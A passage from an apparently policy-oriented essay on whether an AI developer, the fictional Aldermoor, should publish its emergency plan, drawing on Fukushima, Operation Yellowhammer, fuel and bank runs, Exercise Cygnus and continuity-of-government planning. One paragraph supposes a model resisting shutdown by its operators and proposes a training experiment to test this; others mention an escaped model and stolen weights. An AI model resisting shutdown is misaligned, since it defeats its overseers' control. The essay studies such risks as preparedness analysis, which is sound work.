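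AI also makes it easier to combine harmless facts. Shapiro and Siegel recount that in 2003 Sean Gorman, a doctoral student, used public information to map US fibre-optic networks and found the points where damage would do most harm. That took expert work over a long period, but a person with a capable AI agent could now attempt something similar much faster. This undermines one of the government's assumptions about chemical plants. In 2000 the agencies worried less about visitors' handwritten notes than about the release of official documents, partly because typing up the notes and assembling a database would take so much effort. Software can now read handwriting, although visitors still have to show identification and keep to the monthly limit.

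A developer can use the same ability before it publishes. Aldermoor could give a model the redacted plan, let it search public sources, and see how many of the missing details it can work out. If the model can identify a site from a planning application and a job advertisement, blacking out the address protects very little. In the two-site example, this would mean that *q* is well above one half. Aldermoor would then do better to strengthen the site than to argue about the redaction.

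Publication has also become harder to reverse. After September 2001, the EPA took even the unrestricted parts of the chemical plans off its website, which limited later access but didn't remove copies people had already made. A company can't remove its plan from models that others have already trained, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it. Aldermoor could ask other developers to leave the page out of their training data, but a careless or hostile developer might ignore the request. Publishing the outline first and adding detail later is therefore sensible.

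It is uncertain whether a model that knew the outline would be more dangerous. If Gruetzemacher's deterrence argument is right, the model might be less likely to resist. But a plan full of descriptions of machines fighting their operators might make it more likely to resist. Developers could test this cheaply by training two copies of a small model, with a fictional plan in the training text of only one, and comparing how the copies respond to instructions to stop. Developers could then repeat the test with the exact triggers included, to see whether the detail makes more difference than the outline.

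## Whether publication causes panic

Most readers of a published plan would not want to attack anyone, but officials often worry that they would panic. If that worry is right, Aldermoor has a reason to hide even the parts of its plan that are useless to an attacker. Whether it is right depends partly on what people mean by panic, because buying extra tinned food, selling shares and trampling a stranger are very different reactions.

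### What disaster researchers mean by panic

*The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001), a survey by one of the founders of disaster research, describes two main ways sociologists have used the word "panic". Some use it for extreme and groundless fear, and others for flight in which people abandon even the strongest social norms, as when a parent leaves young children behind to escape. Flight is easier to study because it is simpler to find out whether people ran than whether their fear was justified.

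*Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists four conditions that must usually coincide before people panic in this second sense. They see an immediate threat of being trapped in a confined space, the escape routes seem to be closing fast, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. Someone reading Aldermoor's plan at home is unlikely to face any of these conditions.

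Fear, hoarding and financial runs should be distinguished from panic. Someone who reads the plan and sleeps badly is afraid, and someone who buys a month's supply of food is hoarding. Hoarders can empty the shops while staying calm. In a bank run, customers withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same, and in a market fall, investors sell because they expect prices to drop. Quarantelli left financial panics to economists, so his conclusions don't rule out a run.

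Panic flight is rare, usually involves a handful of people and ends quickly. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a crush at a rock concert that killed 11. Quarantelli reports that even in these cases, most people cooperated and few competed ruthlessly to get out. When a flood threatened Denver in 1965, 92% of the families who evacuated left together. Mawson (2005) also found that mutual aid is common in disasters.

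A Swedish case is closer to publishing a plan, because people were reacting to news. In 1973 a radio station broadcast a fictional report of a nuclear accident that had sent radioactive clouds over southern Sweden. Within an hour, other media were describing widespread panic, but journalists had invented almost all of it. Karl Erik Rosengren and colleagues surveyed the audience and found that fewer than 10% had believed the broadcast at all, fewer than 1% had done anything in response, and nobody had fled.

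Researchers who define panic this narrowly are bound to find less of it. Survivors may also be reluctant to admit that they pushed past someone. Most of the research concerns fires, floods and other dangers that people can see and that soon pass. If an AI system cut off power and banking across a country, people might be unsure for weeks about what was happening, and nobody has studied a disaster quite like that.

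### Officials who fear panic

Popular culture encourages people to expect panic. The sociologist Lee Clarke pointed out that films such as *Independence Day* show people climbing over friends and family to save themselves. Officials also expect the public to panic, and acting on that expectation may do more harm than the panic would.

*Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) describes how powerful people can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. Its examples include the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Other writers now often use "elite panic" to mean the fear of panic, when officials base decisions on their fear of how the public will react. Clarke and Chess called their argument "evocative, not definitive". It is hard to test because an official who was afraid of blame may say afterwards that he was afraid of panic.

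AI executives could make the same mistake. Much of the private planning Curi described was about public anger, and a company preoccupied with that anger may hide information its customers need.

### Fukushima, 2011

After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The government withheld a worst-case scenario and forecasts of where the fallout would go, and officials later cited fear of public alarm as a reason for both decisions.

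The prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked Shunsuke Kondo, head of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, what might happen if workers lost control of the plant. Kondo delivered a 15-page report on 25 March. According to the Associated Press' *Japan kept silent on worst nuclear crisis scenario* (2012), he wrote that the government might have to order everyone within 170 kilometres to leave and offer voluntary evacuation to those within 250. The larger area included Tokyo and its suburbs, where 35 million people lived.

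A small group of senior officials saw the document and decided to keep it secret. They treated it as Kondo's personal property until the end of December so that they could deny its existence, according to *Cabinet kept alarming nuke report secret* (The Japan Times, 2012). At a government briefing on 31 March, Bosch and other foreign companies asked about the worst-case scenario because they had to decide whether to keep employees in Tokyo. *Fukushima Crisis Concealed* (Quintana, 2012) reports that a foreign ministry official repeatedly refused to answer and insisted that the capital was open for business.

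Goshi Hosono, the minister in charge of the crisis, acknowledged the document on 6 January 2012, and journalists described its contents later that month. Hosono said it was hypothetical, that residents would have had enough time to leave, and that publishing it might have caused "excessive and unnecessary worry". Kondo told The Japan Times (2012) that the scenario was "total fiction". According to the Daily Herald, he also said the authorities would have had as much as a week or two to widen the evacuation.

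The government had some reason to withhold the scenario in March. Evacuation is itself dangerous, and Japan's parliamentary inquiry found that at least 60 patients died that month after staff moved them out of hospitals near the plant. If even a small share of Tokyo's residents had left at once, they might have blocked roads that other people needed more urgently. But this argument weakened as workers brought the reactors under control, yet officials hid the document for nine months. Officials could also have told Bosch what Kondo later told reporters, that people would probably have had time to get out.

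Tokyo's residents had plenty of other alarming news. They could watch the explosions online, the United States was recommending that people stay 80 kilometres from the plant, and several embassies had advised their citizens to leave the capital. Some people left and some hoarded supplies, but there was no mass flight. On 23 March officials warned that the city's tap water contained too much radioactive iodine for babies, and shops quickly sold out of bottled water. In response, the city government handed out 240,000 bottles to families with infants.

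People near the Fukushima plant urgently needed fallout forecasts. A government system called SPEEDI had been predicting the movement of radioactive material every hour since the afternoon of 11 March 2011. On 15 March, leaders of the science ministry discussed results that included a simulated release of all the radioactive material in the reactors. An internal document stated that the prediction "could by no means be released to the public", according to The Japan Times' *Ministry hid data on fallout from public* (2012). Participants later gave conflicting accounts of the meeting, including whether anyone had warned of confusing the public. That afternoon, people leaving Minamisoma and Namie probably travelled in the same direction as the fallout.

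The government released its first SPEEDI results on 23 March. In April, officials nearly agreed to withhold the calculations based on assumed releases because they thought these would confuse people. Then the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, told them to publish everything, and they had done so by 3 May.

Officials have given several reasons for the delay. Hosono said they had feared "creating a panic", according to *Anger in Japan Over Withheld Radiation Forecasts*, a New York Times report. Toshiso Kosako, who had advised Kan on radiation, said the prime minister's office did not want responsibility for costly evacuations if the estimates proved wrong. Funabashi and Dickson mention both fears in *Fukushima*. They also quote a science ministry official who told a member of parliament that the ministry's job was research under "normal conditions", not in emergencies.

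Investigators disagreed about how useful the forecasts would have been. The plant had lost power and could not send data, so nobody knew how much radioactive material was escaping. Because SPEEDI's operators assumed a minute release of one becquerel an hour, their regular maps showed where the material would go but not what dose people would receive. The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the forecasts had limited use in deciding on evacuations and that Japan should improve its radiation monitoring instead. A government inquiry and an independent one thought officials should have used the forecasts.

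*Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* compares SPEEDI's forecasts with measurements from around the plant. The forecasts tracked the main plumes to within a few hours, but they were poor when there was hardly any wind. At 6:51 on the morning of 15 March, officials received a forecast of heavy contamination to the northwest, and radiation there rose sharply that evening. Even without exact doses, that forecast could have helped people who were about to drive northwest choose another road. Chino, who wrote the paper, worked for the agency that developed SPEEDI and so had an interest in defending it, but anyone can check his comparison against the published measurements.

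The delay also damaged trust. Funabashi and Dickson write that the media spent weeks on the story of a government cover-up, and that public distrust extended well beyond the forecasts. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Communication in the Fukushima Crisis* quotes Geoff Brumfiel, who covered the accident for *Nature*, as saying that officials had "spread more fear than anything else they probably could have done" by withholding information. That is one journalist's impression, and journalists tend to favour disclosure.

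### Operation Yellowhammer, 2019

Operation Yellowhammer was the British government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, which could have happened on 31 October 2019. Its worst-case assumptions became public more than two months earlier, when the *Sunday Times* published a leaked copy on 18 August. On 9 September the House of Commons voted to make the government release its Yellowhammer documents, and two days later ministers published the assumptions.

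In the UK's *Government Response to the Humble Address Motion* (2019), officials said that in the worst case, lorry traffic on the shortest Channel routes could fall to 40–60% of its normal level within a day, and lorries might wait up to two and a half days to cross. They expected higher food prices and less choice but no overall shortage, and warned that panic buying could itself disrupt supplies.

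Ministers redacted one paragraph of the UK government's *Operation Yellowhammer* (2019), saying it was commercially sensitive, and offered to let Privy Counsellors, who are mostly senior politicians, read it in person. But the paragraph was already in the leaked version. In it, officials wrote that two oil refineries might close, which would cut about 2,000 jobs and lead to strikes that disrupted fuel supplies for a week or two. They also admitted that the government's own tariff policy had inadvertently undermined the industry's plans to avoid this, so the paragraph was embarrassing as well as commercially sensitive.

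The leaked copy of the UK government's Yellowhammer assumptions was headed "base scenario", while the published copy described them only as a "reasonable worst case". The government's *Yellowhammer Factsheet* (2019) says officials never meant the assumptions as a prediction. Aldermoor could avoid a similar argument by stating how likely it thinks each emergency is, or admitting that it doesn't know.

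Shoppers hardly reacted to the leak. Reuters (2019) reported that in the 12 weeks to 8 September, which included the three weeks after the leak, households spent 0.5% more on groceries than a year earlier but bought 0.9% fewer items. The market research company Kantar saw no evidence of consumers stockpiling, though supermarkets had built up stocks of toilet rolls, tinned tomatoes and olive oil.

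Kantar's sales figures to 6 October cover almost exactly the four weeks after official publication. Reuters reported that sales of dry pasta were up 9% on the year before and healthcare products 7%, but canned goods were down 2% and frozen food 1%. Some households may have been stocking up, but people who seriously expected a food shortage would be unlikely to have bought less canned food. It is harder to tell whether publication changed opinions, because the survey of 1,144 adults in Kantar's *Supermarket sales growth accelerates in the UK* (2019) ended on 9 September, two days before official publication.

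Currency traders were calm too. The currency broker WorldFirst noted that the pound opened about 0.2% lower against the dollar after the leak, but the governor of the Bank of England had also just warned of an "instantaneous shock" from leaving without a deal. Official publication did not push the pound lower, according to FXStreet (2019), which noted that traders already knew the contents and that a bill to prevent a no-deal exit had just become law. Reuters (2019) reported that the pound fell on 28 August, when Prime Minister Boris Johnson moved to suspend Parliament. Traders probably cared more about whether Britain would leave without a deal than about how officials described the consequences.

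The British public had been hearing warnings about a no-deal Brexit for more than a year, and Parliament could still prevent one. A plan for an AI catastrophe might shock people more.

### Runs on a service

People can do a lot of damage together even when each behaves sensibly. In September 2021, news leaked that BP had told the British government it would have to restrict fuel deliveries because it was short of lorry drivers. Motorists rushed to fill their tanks, and within days the Petrol Retailers Association said up to two-thirds of its nearly 5,500 members' sites had run dry. Drivers who waited risked finding no petrol, but because so many hurried, a small shortage became a serious one.

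The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig described bank runs in a similar way in 1983. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. Customers who expect others to leave their money in the bank should do the same, but customers who expect a rush should try to withdraw first.

Aldermoor's customers could face the same choice. Suppose 100 hospitals use its model and a rival has room for only 40. A rumour spreads that there is a 15% chance of a shutdown tonight. Moving to the rival costs a hospital $10,000, and having no model during a shutdown costs it $100,000. If all the hospitals wait and a shutdown happens, 40 will move to the rival and 60 will have no model, so the expected cost to each of waiting is 0.15 × (0.6 × $100,000 + 0.4 × $10,000) = $9,600. That is slightly less than the $10,000 cost of moving now, so a hospital that trusts the others to wait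 should wait too.

Now suppose that five hospitals panic and move. The other 95 are left with 35 places, which raises the expected cost of waiting to about $10,030. Moving is now cheaper, at $10,000, and each hospital that moves raises the expected cost of waiting for the rest. Once the places run out, 40 hospitals have paid $10,000 each and the other 60 face an expected cost of $15,000 each. The average is $13,000, about a third more than if everyone had waited.

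Aldermoor could start this kind of run by promising backups on a first-come, first-served basis. It could prevent one by assigning the 40 places in advance and telling the other 60 hospitals to practise working manually, because then no hospital would gain by moving early. Governments stop bank runs in a similar way. The run on Northern Rock in 2007 ended after the British government guaranteed customers' deposits.

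A published trigger can also cause a rush. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. Investors afraid of being locked in sold faster as the index approached the limit. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, once after less than half an hour, and regulators suspended the rule. If Aldermoor published the exact alarm reading at which it would cut off ordinary customers, they might rush to finish their work as the alarm neared that level. That is another reason to keep alarm settings confidential.

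### Share prices

Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic are publicly traded, so investors would also read their plans. An investor who expects others to sell has a reason to sell first, and a share price can fall far in a morning. But when investors sell shares, other investors pay for them, so the company doesn't lose cash as a bank does when depositors withdraw their money. Aldermoor's servers and security team would keep working if its share price halved. The company would be in more trouble if it needed to raise money during the emergency, or if engineers paid partly in shares began to leave.

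Investors may also have good reason to sell. If they learn from the plan that only two engineers can shut the model down, they have been paying too much for the shares, and a fall in the price is not a sign of panic. The rise in Anthropic's shares after its training delay suggests that investors don't always punish caution. However, one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a six-week delay is much less frightening than a plan for mass casualties.

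A listed company can't usually keep a major incident secret for long. Under American rules, it must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is important to investors, unless the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. The theft of a leading model's weights would almost certainly count as important to investors. If Aldermoor had never published a plan, investors and customers would learn of the theft without knowing what the company would do next.

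### Before and during a crisis

People learn little about immediate danger from a plan that a company publishes on an ordinary day. If the company publishes the same plan during an emergency, people will assume that the company expects to use it. Northern Rock's customers reacted this way when they heard that the bank had asked for emergency support.

Early publication also gives people time to prepare without competing with one another. Hospitals could arrange backups over several months, and a rival developer that saw how many hospitals were relying on it as a backup could add capacity. Families near American nuclear plants get emergency instructions every year for the same reason.

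Japan's government had largely wasted that opportunity before 2011. The Harvard Gazette's *Japan's mistakes* (2012) reports that Yoichi Funabashi, who chaired the foundation behind an independent review of the accident, said officials' reluctance to alarm the public had proved harmful. People had heard for years that the plants were absolutely safe. By the time Kondo delivered his scenario, publishing it would have meant presenting it to a frightened and unprepared public.

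During a crisis, a company should quickly publish whatever people need to know to act. Residents near Fukushima needed to know the direction of the fallout. Aldermoor's customers would need to know which services were about to stop, when, and what to use instead. The company could reasonably hold back speculation about what an escaped model might do next, as long as it didn't deny having considered the worst case.

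Aldermoor would also have to explain what it published. Martin Fackler, who covered Fukushima for the New York Times, recalled that officials said almost nothing for ten days and then released "crates of numbers" without explanation. Toshio Katsukawa, a fisheries specialist whose online advice on food safety became popular after the accident, found that most people could accept uncertainty if someone explained it carefully. Aldermoor could write its warnings in advance and test them on hospital staff, which would be much easier than drafting them during an emergency.

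A company that keeps a response secret while it is under way, as the Bank of England did in 2008, should still have an explanation ready in case the news gets out, as BP's warning did.

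## Whether secret plans go uncorrected

If Aldermoor keeps its plan secret, outsiders can't point out its mistakes. Supporters of publication argue that such mistakes go uncorrected until an emergency exposes them. Pandemic planning is a good test of this claim, because British and American officials published some of their plans and exercise results, kept others secret, and then faced a real pandemic in 2020.

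### Exercise Cygnus

Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the National Health Service (NHS), local emergency planning groups and six prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a simulation of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the virus affected up to half the British population and could kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. The exercise was set in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the government had ordered a vaccine but hadn't yet received it.

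Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), which the agency finished in July 2017, found the chain of command sound. But it judged the country's plans, policies and capability "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Nobody had an overview of the many separate plans, and some were out of date. Some organisations had nothing in writing and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Participants had also discussed mass burials and rationing hospital care without evidence of how the public would react.

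One warning was about the NHS's plan to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care. Local officials doubted that social care could cope. According to Britain's National Audit Office, hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes in one month of spring 2020, many of them not tested for COVID-19. Researchers still disagree about how many outbreaks this caused.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that private care home providers, who had not seen the warning, and the Royal College of Nursing had been unable to learn from Cygnus. Local emergency planning groups were on the Cygnus report's distribution list, but the Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained a copy only in 2020, after another organisation went to court.

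Officials shared even less about Exercise Alice, which they held in February 2016 to prepare for an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people, and agreed on 12 actions. These included writing a paper on South Korea's experience and comparing quarantine with self-isolation at home. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed those two. The Local Government Association first heard of Alice in autumn 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, told the Inquiry that knowing quarantine might matter "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". He was speaking with hindsight, but this is about the best evidence there is that secrecy stopped someone from improving a plan.

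### What became of the 22 lessons

Campaigners requested the Cygnus findings under freedom-of-information law in April 2020, and *The Guardian* published a leaked copy of the report in May. According to a timeline by the campaign site Cygnus Reports, the health department put off its decision four times before the information regulator ordered it to respond. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, released the report on 20 October. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government later said that it did not routinely publish such reports and had feared that publishing this one might harm its response to Covid-19. Mondaq's *Response to announcement of publication of Cygnus report* (2020) reports that the two people behind the request thought the official version was identical to the leak and left out fuller findings held in other documents.

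Hancock told Parliament that the government had accepted all 22 of the report's recommendations and had "acted on each", according to Parallel Parliament (2020). Four months earlier, an official progress table listed 14 of the 22 as incomplete. Both could be true, since officials can act on a recommendation without finishing the work. The table was much more informative than the minister's statement, but the public didn't see it at the time.

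The UK Covid-19 Inquiry and a progress document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released show how far some of the work had got:

| Work arising from Cygnus | Progress by the first half of 2020 |
|---|---|
| Emergency legislation | Drafted; it became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020 |
| Plans for managing large numbers of deaths | Partly complete |
| Extra capacity in hospitals and social care | Incomplete |
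| Review of the national influenza strategy | Incomplete |
| A single description of who does what in a pandemic | Not yet taken forward |

The board responsible for this work did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Many of its staff had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for a no-deal Brexit, but the Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway. Two former ministers said Yellowhammer had also helped, because it brought in about 15,000 extra staff and taught officials about supply chains.

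It is much less clear that secrecy was to blame. The Inquiry attributed the inaction to competing demands on staff, bureaucracy and poor institutional memory, and called a lack of openness only "a possible cause". People with the power to act already knew about Cygnus. A committee of senior ministers discussed pandemic planning in February 2017 without mentioning the exercise's main conclusion, and never met again. Hancock learned of Cygnus and of the board set up to deal with it, and found this "reassuring".

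Publishing the Cygnus report in 2017 would therefore have told ministers little, but it could have put them under pressure. Nurses and care home owners had good reason to ask why work on social care was late. They would still probably not have learned from the report that Britain had no system for mass testing, because the exercise covered only influenza and its scenario began too late in the outbreak to test whether anyone could stop the virus from spreading.

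### Exercise Pegasus

In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the four governments of the UK publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevented it. It also recommended that they publish an action plan within six months, naming the organisation responsible for each step, and keep these documents in one online archive. All four had replied by 16 January 2025, according to the Inquiry's *About this module*. Scotland made a looser commitment to publish lessons "to the extent possible" within six months of each exercise, according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026).

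The next big exercise, Pegasus, took place on three days between 18 September and 30 October 2025. Participants faced a new enterovirus from a fictional island (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A minister promised to publish the findings as part of the government's "commitment to transparency" (UK Parliament, 2025).

Three months after the last of those days was the end of January 2026, but the UK government promised a full report for winter 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The government had a reason to wait, because it planned a final phase on recovery for summer 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*. Yet its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaces the 2011 influenza strategy, already draws on early findings from Pegasus. Without the full report, outsiders can't check whether the new strategy deals with the weaknesses the exercise revealed.

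The government has been more open about its progress. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard that tracks what officials have done about the Inquiry's proposals, with an update in November 2026. If a similar page had existed for Cygnus in 2019, anyone could have seen that most of the work was unfinished.

Publishing criticism of Britain's resilience plans has not fixed them. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* called them "largely out of date" because they deal with one emergency at a time. The committee found dozens of strategies and action plans, most of them unconnected to the others. Public Health England had made much the same complaint after Cygnus, and that complaint had been public for six years.

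### Crimson Contagion and the White House playbook

The US government ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In the scenario, tourists caught a new influenza virus in China and carried it home. In the United States, 110 million people would fall ill and 586,000 would die. A draft report from October 2019 described three problems that recurred in 2020: federal agencies argued over who was in charge, states struggled to find out what equipment they could get, and American factories couldn't make enough masks and syringes.

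Officials had marked the draft "not to be disclosed", and the *New York Times* made it public on 19 March 2020. But a dozen states and many federal agencies had taken part in the exercise, so many people already knew what had gone wrong. The newspaper reported that this knowledge had stayed far below the top levels of the bureaucracy and never received enough attention from the White House or Congress. The White House replied that it had responded to the exercise with an order to improve influenza vaccines. Earlier publication might have drawn attention to the shortages, but it would have given the government only a few months to build up supplies.

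The other American document was a 69-page playbook that National Security Council staff wrote in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It listed questions officials should ask at each stage of an outbreak, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment and what would show that supplies were running out. It named new coronaviruses as a possible threat. *Politico* published the playbook on 25 March 2020 and reported that the Trump administration was briefed on it in 2017 but never adopted it as policy. An official told *Politico* that newer plans had replaced it.

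Again, people who could have used the document knew about it. Publication might still have helped, because a journalist who read the playbook in January 2020 could have asked officials its question about protective equipment two months before hospitals ran short.

An open exercise from the same period does not seem to have changed how governments prepared either. On 18 October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two partners livestreamed Event 201, a simulation in which a new coronavirus killed 65 million people. Governments had very little time to act on it before the real pandemic, so Event 201 is as weak a test of openness as Crimson Contagion is of secrecy. Conspiracy theorists later cited Event 201 as proof that the organisers had planned the pandemic.

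### A public plan that nobody fixed

Britain's influenza strategy is a better test, because it was public for much longer. The Department of Health published it in November 2011, more than eight years before Covid-19 reached the country. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that it had major flaws, "which were there for everyone to see":

- It barely considered how to stop a new virus from spreading.
- It prepared for influenza and assumed that the same plan would work for other diseases.
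- It did not work out which measures would be proportionate to a mild or a severe pandemic.
- It had no proper economic plan, although a pandemic and the response to it could both do great economic damage.

Readers could have found the first flaw with simple arithmetic. The planners assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that, without effective treatment, 2.5% of those people would die, which is 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. Officials planned to manage deaths on this scale rather than prevent them. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers abandoned the strategy and imposed a lockdown that nobody had planned.

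Plenty of capable people could have objected. Many witnesses told the Inquiry that "groupthink" had stopped them, because people in the same circle had come to share assumptions, though two witnesses rejected this explanation. How officials used their scientific advisers also mattered. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on one advisory committee, said that tasks from ministers and officials filled its agendas, leaving no time to consider the unexpected. She had assumed that other groups were discussing the rest.

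No one had to respond to criticism, either. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, urged ministers to decide early in a pandemic how they would keep their response proportionate. The strategy that followed a year later was too vague about this to be useful. In November 2018 officials agreed that the strategy needed a "refresh", meaning minor changes, and they agreed on this again a year later. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, suggested giving such plans an expiry date, after which officials would have to review them thoroughly.

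The strategy's history shows that a bad plan can go uncorrected even when it is public. It doesn't show that secrecy would have been harmless, because the same people would have written a secret strategy and even fewer people would have read it.

### High scores and poor results

Outsiders assessed countries' preparations for pandemics before 2020, and some of their assessments were misleading. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries. The United States ranked first, the United Kingdom second, New Zealand 35th and Vietnam 50th. By the end of 2020, the United States had recorded about 350,000 deaths from Covid-19, Vietnam 35 and New Zealand 25.

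Several studies found this pattern across many countries. Enoch Abbey and colleagues (2020) concluded that the Index had not predicted how countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, fared early in the pandemic. Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between countries' scores and either their speed in detecting the virus or their death rates. A 2022 study in *The Lancet*, led by Thomas Bollyky and Joseph Dieleman, covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It found that standard measures of preparedness, including the Index, had no meaningful link with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

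The scores may be more useful than these findings suggest. Countries with good laboratories record more of their deaths, and rich countries have older populations, who are more likely to die of Covid-19. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) used estimates of excess deaths and adjusted for age. They found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, although the United States still did much worse than its score would predict. Some of these researchers had worked on the Index, so they had an interest in the result, but their adjustments were reasonable.

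The Index relied on public information, so it could show that a country had published a plan but not whether ministers would follow it. Outsiders' ratings of AI developers have much the same weakness.

A good score may also make leaders less willing to look for problems. In February 2020 President Trump held up the American ranking at a White House briefing. Hancock told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that advisers had assured him Britain was among the best-placed countries in the world. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, warned the Inquiry about complacency and called the Index "a very poor indicator of outcomes".

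### Readers who need an answer

Publishing a plan leads to corrections only if competent people examine it and the company has to respond to them. The regulators who sent eight banks criticisms of their plans in 2016 had the expertise to judge the plans and could punish a bank that failed to improve. Critics have examined AI companies' safety frameworks closely, but the companies have mostly been free to ignore the criticism.

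Suppose Aldermoor's plan contains a subtle flaw, and each competent reader has a 10% chance of noticing it. If 20 of them read the plan independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if Aldermoor fixes only a fifth of the flaws that critics report, the chance that it corrects this one is about 18%. With only three readers, the chance that at least one notices falls to 27%. But if Aldermoor has to respond to those three, and so fixes nine-tenths of the flaws they find, the chance of a correction is about 24%. If it had to respond to 20 readers in the same way, the chance would be about 79%.

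These figures assume that readers think independently. Twenty people with the same training may all miss the same flaw, as Britain's influenza planners did.

During Exercise Cygnus, a single reader corrected a plan in private. Officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country to save more lives elsewhere. He refused, and officials then wrote new rules for making such decisions. Hunt was not a medical expert, but nobody could proceed without his answer.

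Aldermoor would struggle to find 20 competent readers for the most technical parts of its plan. Few people outside the leading developers have run a model as large as theirs, and many who have done so still work for a developer or own shares in one. Reviewers would need pay, time and independence from the company. They would also need a detailed plan, because nobody can correct a promise to "take appropriate action".

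Other parts of the plan need different expertise. A hospital manager could tell whether staff can switch to manual working in an hour, and someone who has run an emergency control room could tell whether ten minutes is too long to wait for a decision-maker. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry similarly recommended that governments use "red teams" of outsiders to challenge their plans. It wanted these teams to include people who know nothing about the subject but are good at spotting weak reasoning.

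The company would then have to reply. California requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, but not to answer outside criticism. A stronger rule could give Aldermoor 90 days to accept each serious criticism or publicly explain why it disagreed. Aldermoor would also have to publish a list of the changes it had promised but not yet made, leaving out any weakness an attacker could still exploit.

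Such a rule could produce paperwork instead of improvements. The Inquiry found that British exercise reports had become "an end in themselves", and a developer could likewise answer every criticism and change nothing. Reviewers should therefore ask the developer to show that its changes work. If hospitals say they need three hours to switch to manual working, Aldermoor should give them three hours in the next drill or explain why it can't.

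## Whether confidential oversight can replace publication

Developers might show their full plans only to a few officials or auditors with security clearance, who would check them on the public's behalf. This can correct more mistakes than publication if the company must answer these reviewers but could ignore the public. Governments have long relied on closed review for continuity-of-government plans, which set out how a state would keep running if an attack or disaster killed its leaders or destroyed its capital.

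### Public authority and secret locations

In the United States, anyone can look up who takes over if the president dies. Power passes to the vice president and then, under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and cabinet members in a fixed order.

General policy can be public too. In the White House's *National Security and Homeland Security Presidential Directive* (2007), President George W. Bush told agencies to assume that they would get no warning of a disaster. They had to be fully working at another site within 12 hours and able to stay there for up to 30 days. They also had to write down in advance who would take over from whom, and test their plans every year. Bush classified all the annexes except one, which sorts agencies into categories. PPD-40, a later directive that also has annexes, now guides continuity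 planning at the Department of Defense.

Authority has to be public because it works only if other people recognise it. A general who receives an order after a nuclear attack must know whether the person giving it is the president. An enemy learns little from the line of succession, since everyone knows who the vice president is, and killing one person in it only passes power to the next. The address of a bunker or data centre is useful mainly to an enemy, who could aim a missile at it.

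The Reagan administration also planned for a secret succession in the 1980s. ABC News' *Secret 'Armageddon Plan' in Motion on 9/11* quotes the journalist James Mann, who found that officials had set up three teams of about 50 people, each with a cabinet member ready to become president. If nuclear war seemed imminent, the teams would leave Washington for different parts of the country, and each in turn could take over the government. According to Mann, neither the Constitution nor any federal law authorised this. AP's *Secret Agency Devises Plan for Post-Attack Government* relayed a CNN report that traced the programme to a secret 1982 directive.

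The planners then had to work out how the new president could prove he was genuine. Mann wrote in *The Atlantic* that one idea was for the president to order a submarine to surface, which would show the Soviet Union that he controlled the armed forces. A published list of successors makes such proof much less necessary.

Publication has also let outsiders find faults in the official line of succession. The Continuity of Government Commission's *The Continuity of the Presidency* points out that everyone in the line is based in Washington, so a single attack could kill most of them and leave people unsure who was in charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Succession* notes that an acting president can be "bumped" by someone who takes a higher office in the line. Congress has done little about either problem, and in 2006 it added another official who works in Washington, the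 secretary of homeland security.

Aldermoor's list of deputies is like a presidential line of succession. If a deputy phones the cloud provider at one in the morning and asks it to cut off the model, the provider's staff need to know whether to obey. But a whole country has to recognise a president, and only a few organisations take instructions from Aldermoor, so the company could give them the list privately. Its best reason to publish the job titles is therefore accountability.

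### Plans that Congress could not read

In 2007 Peter DeFazio, a Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, asked to read the classified annexes to Bush's directive. The White House approved the request and then refused it, according to a statement from his office published in the Columbus Free Press. A spokesman would not explain the refusal, according to *Congressman denied access to emergency powers info*, a press report from that July. DeFazio asked again with the chairmen of the committee and its oversight subcommittee, and the White House refused all three.

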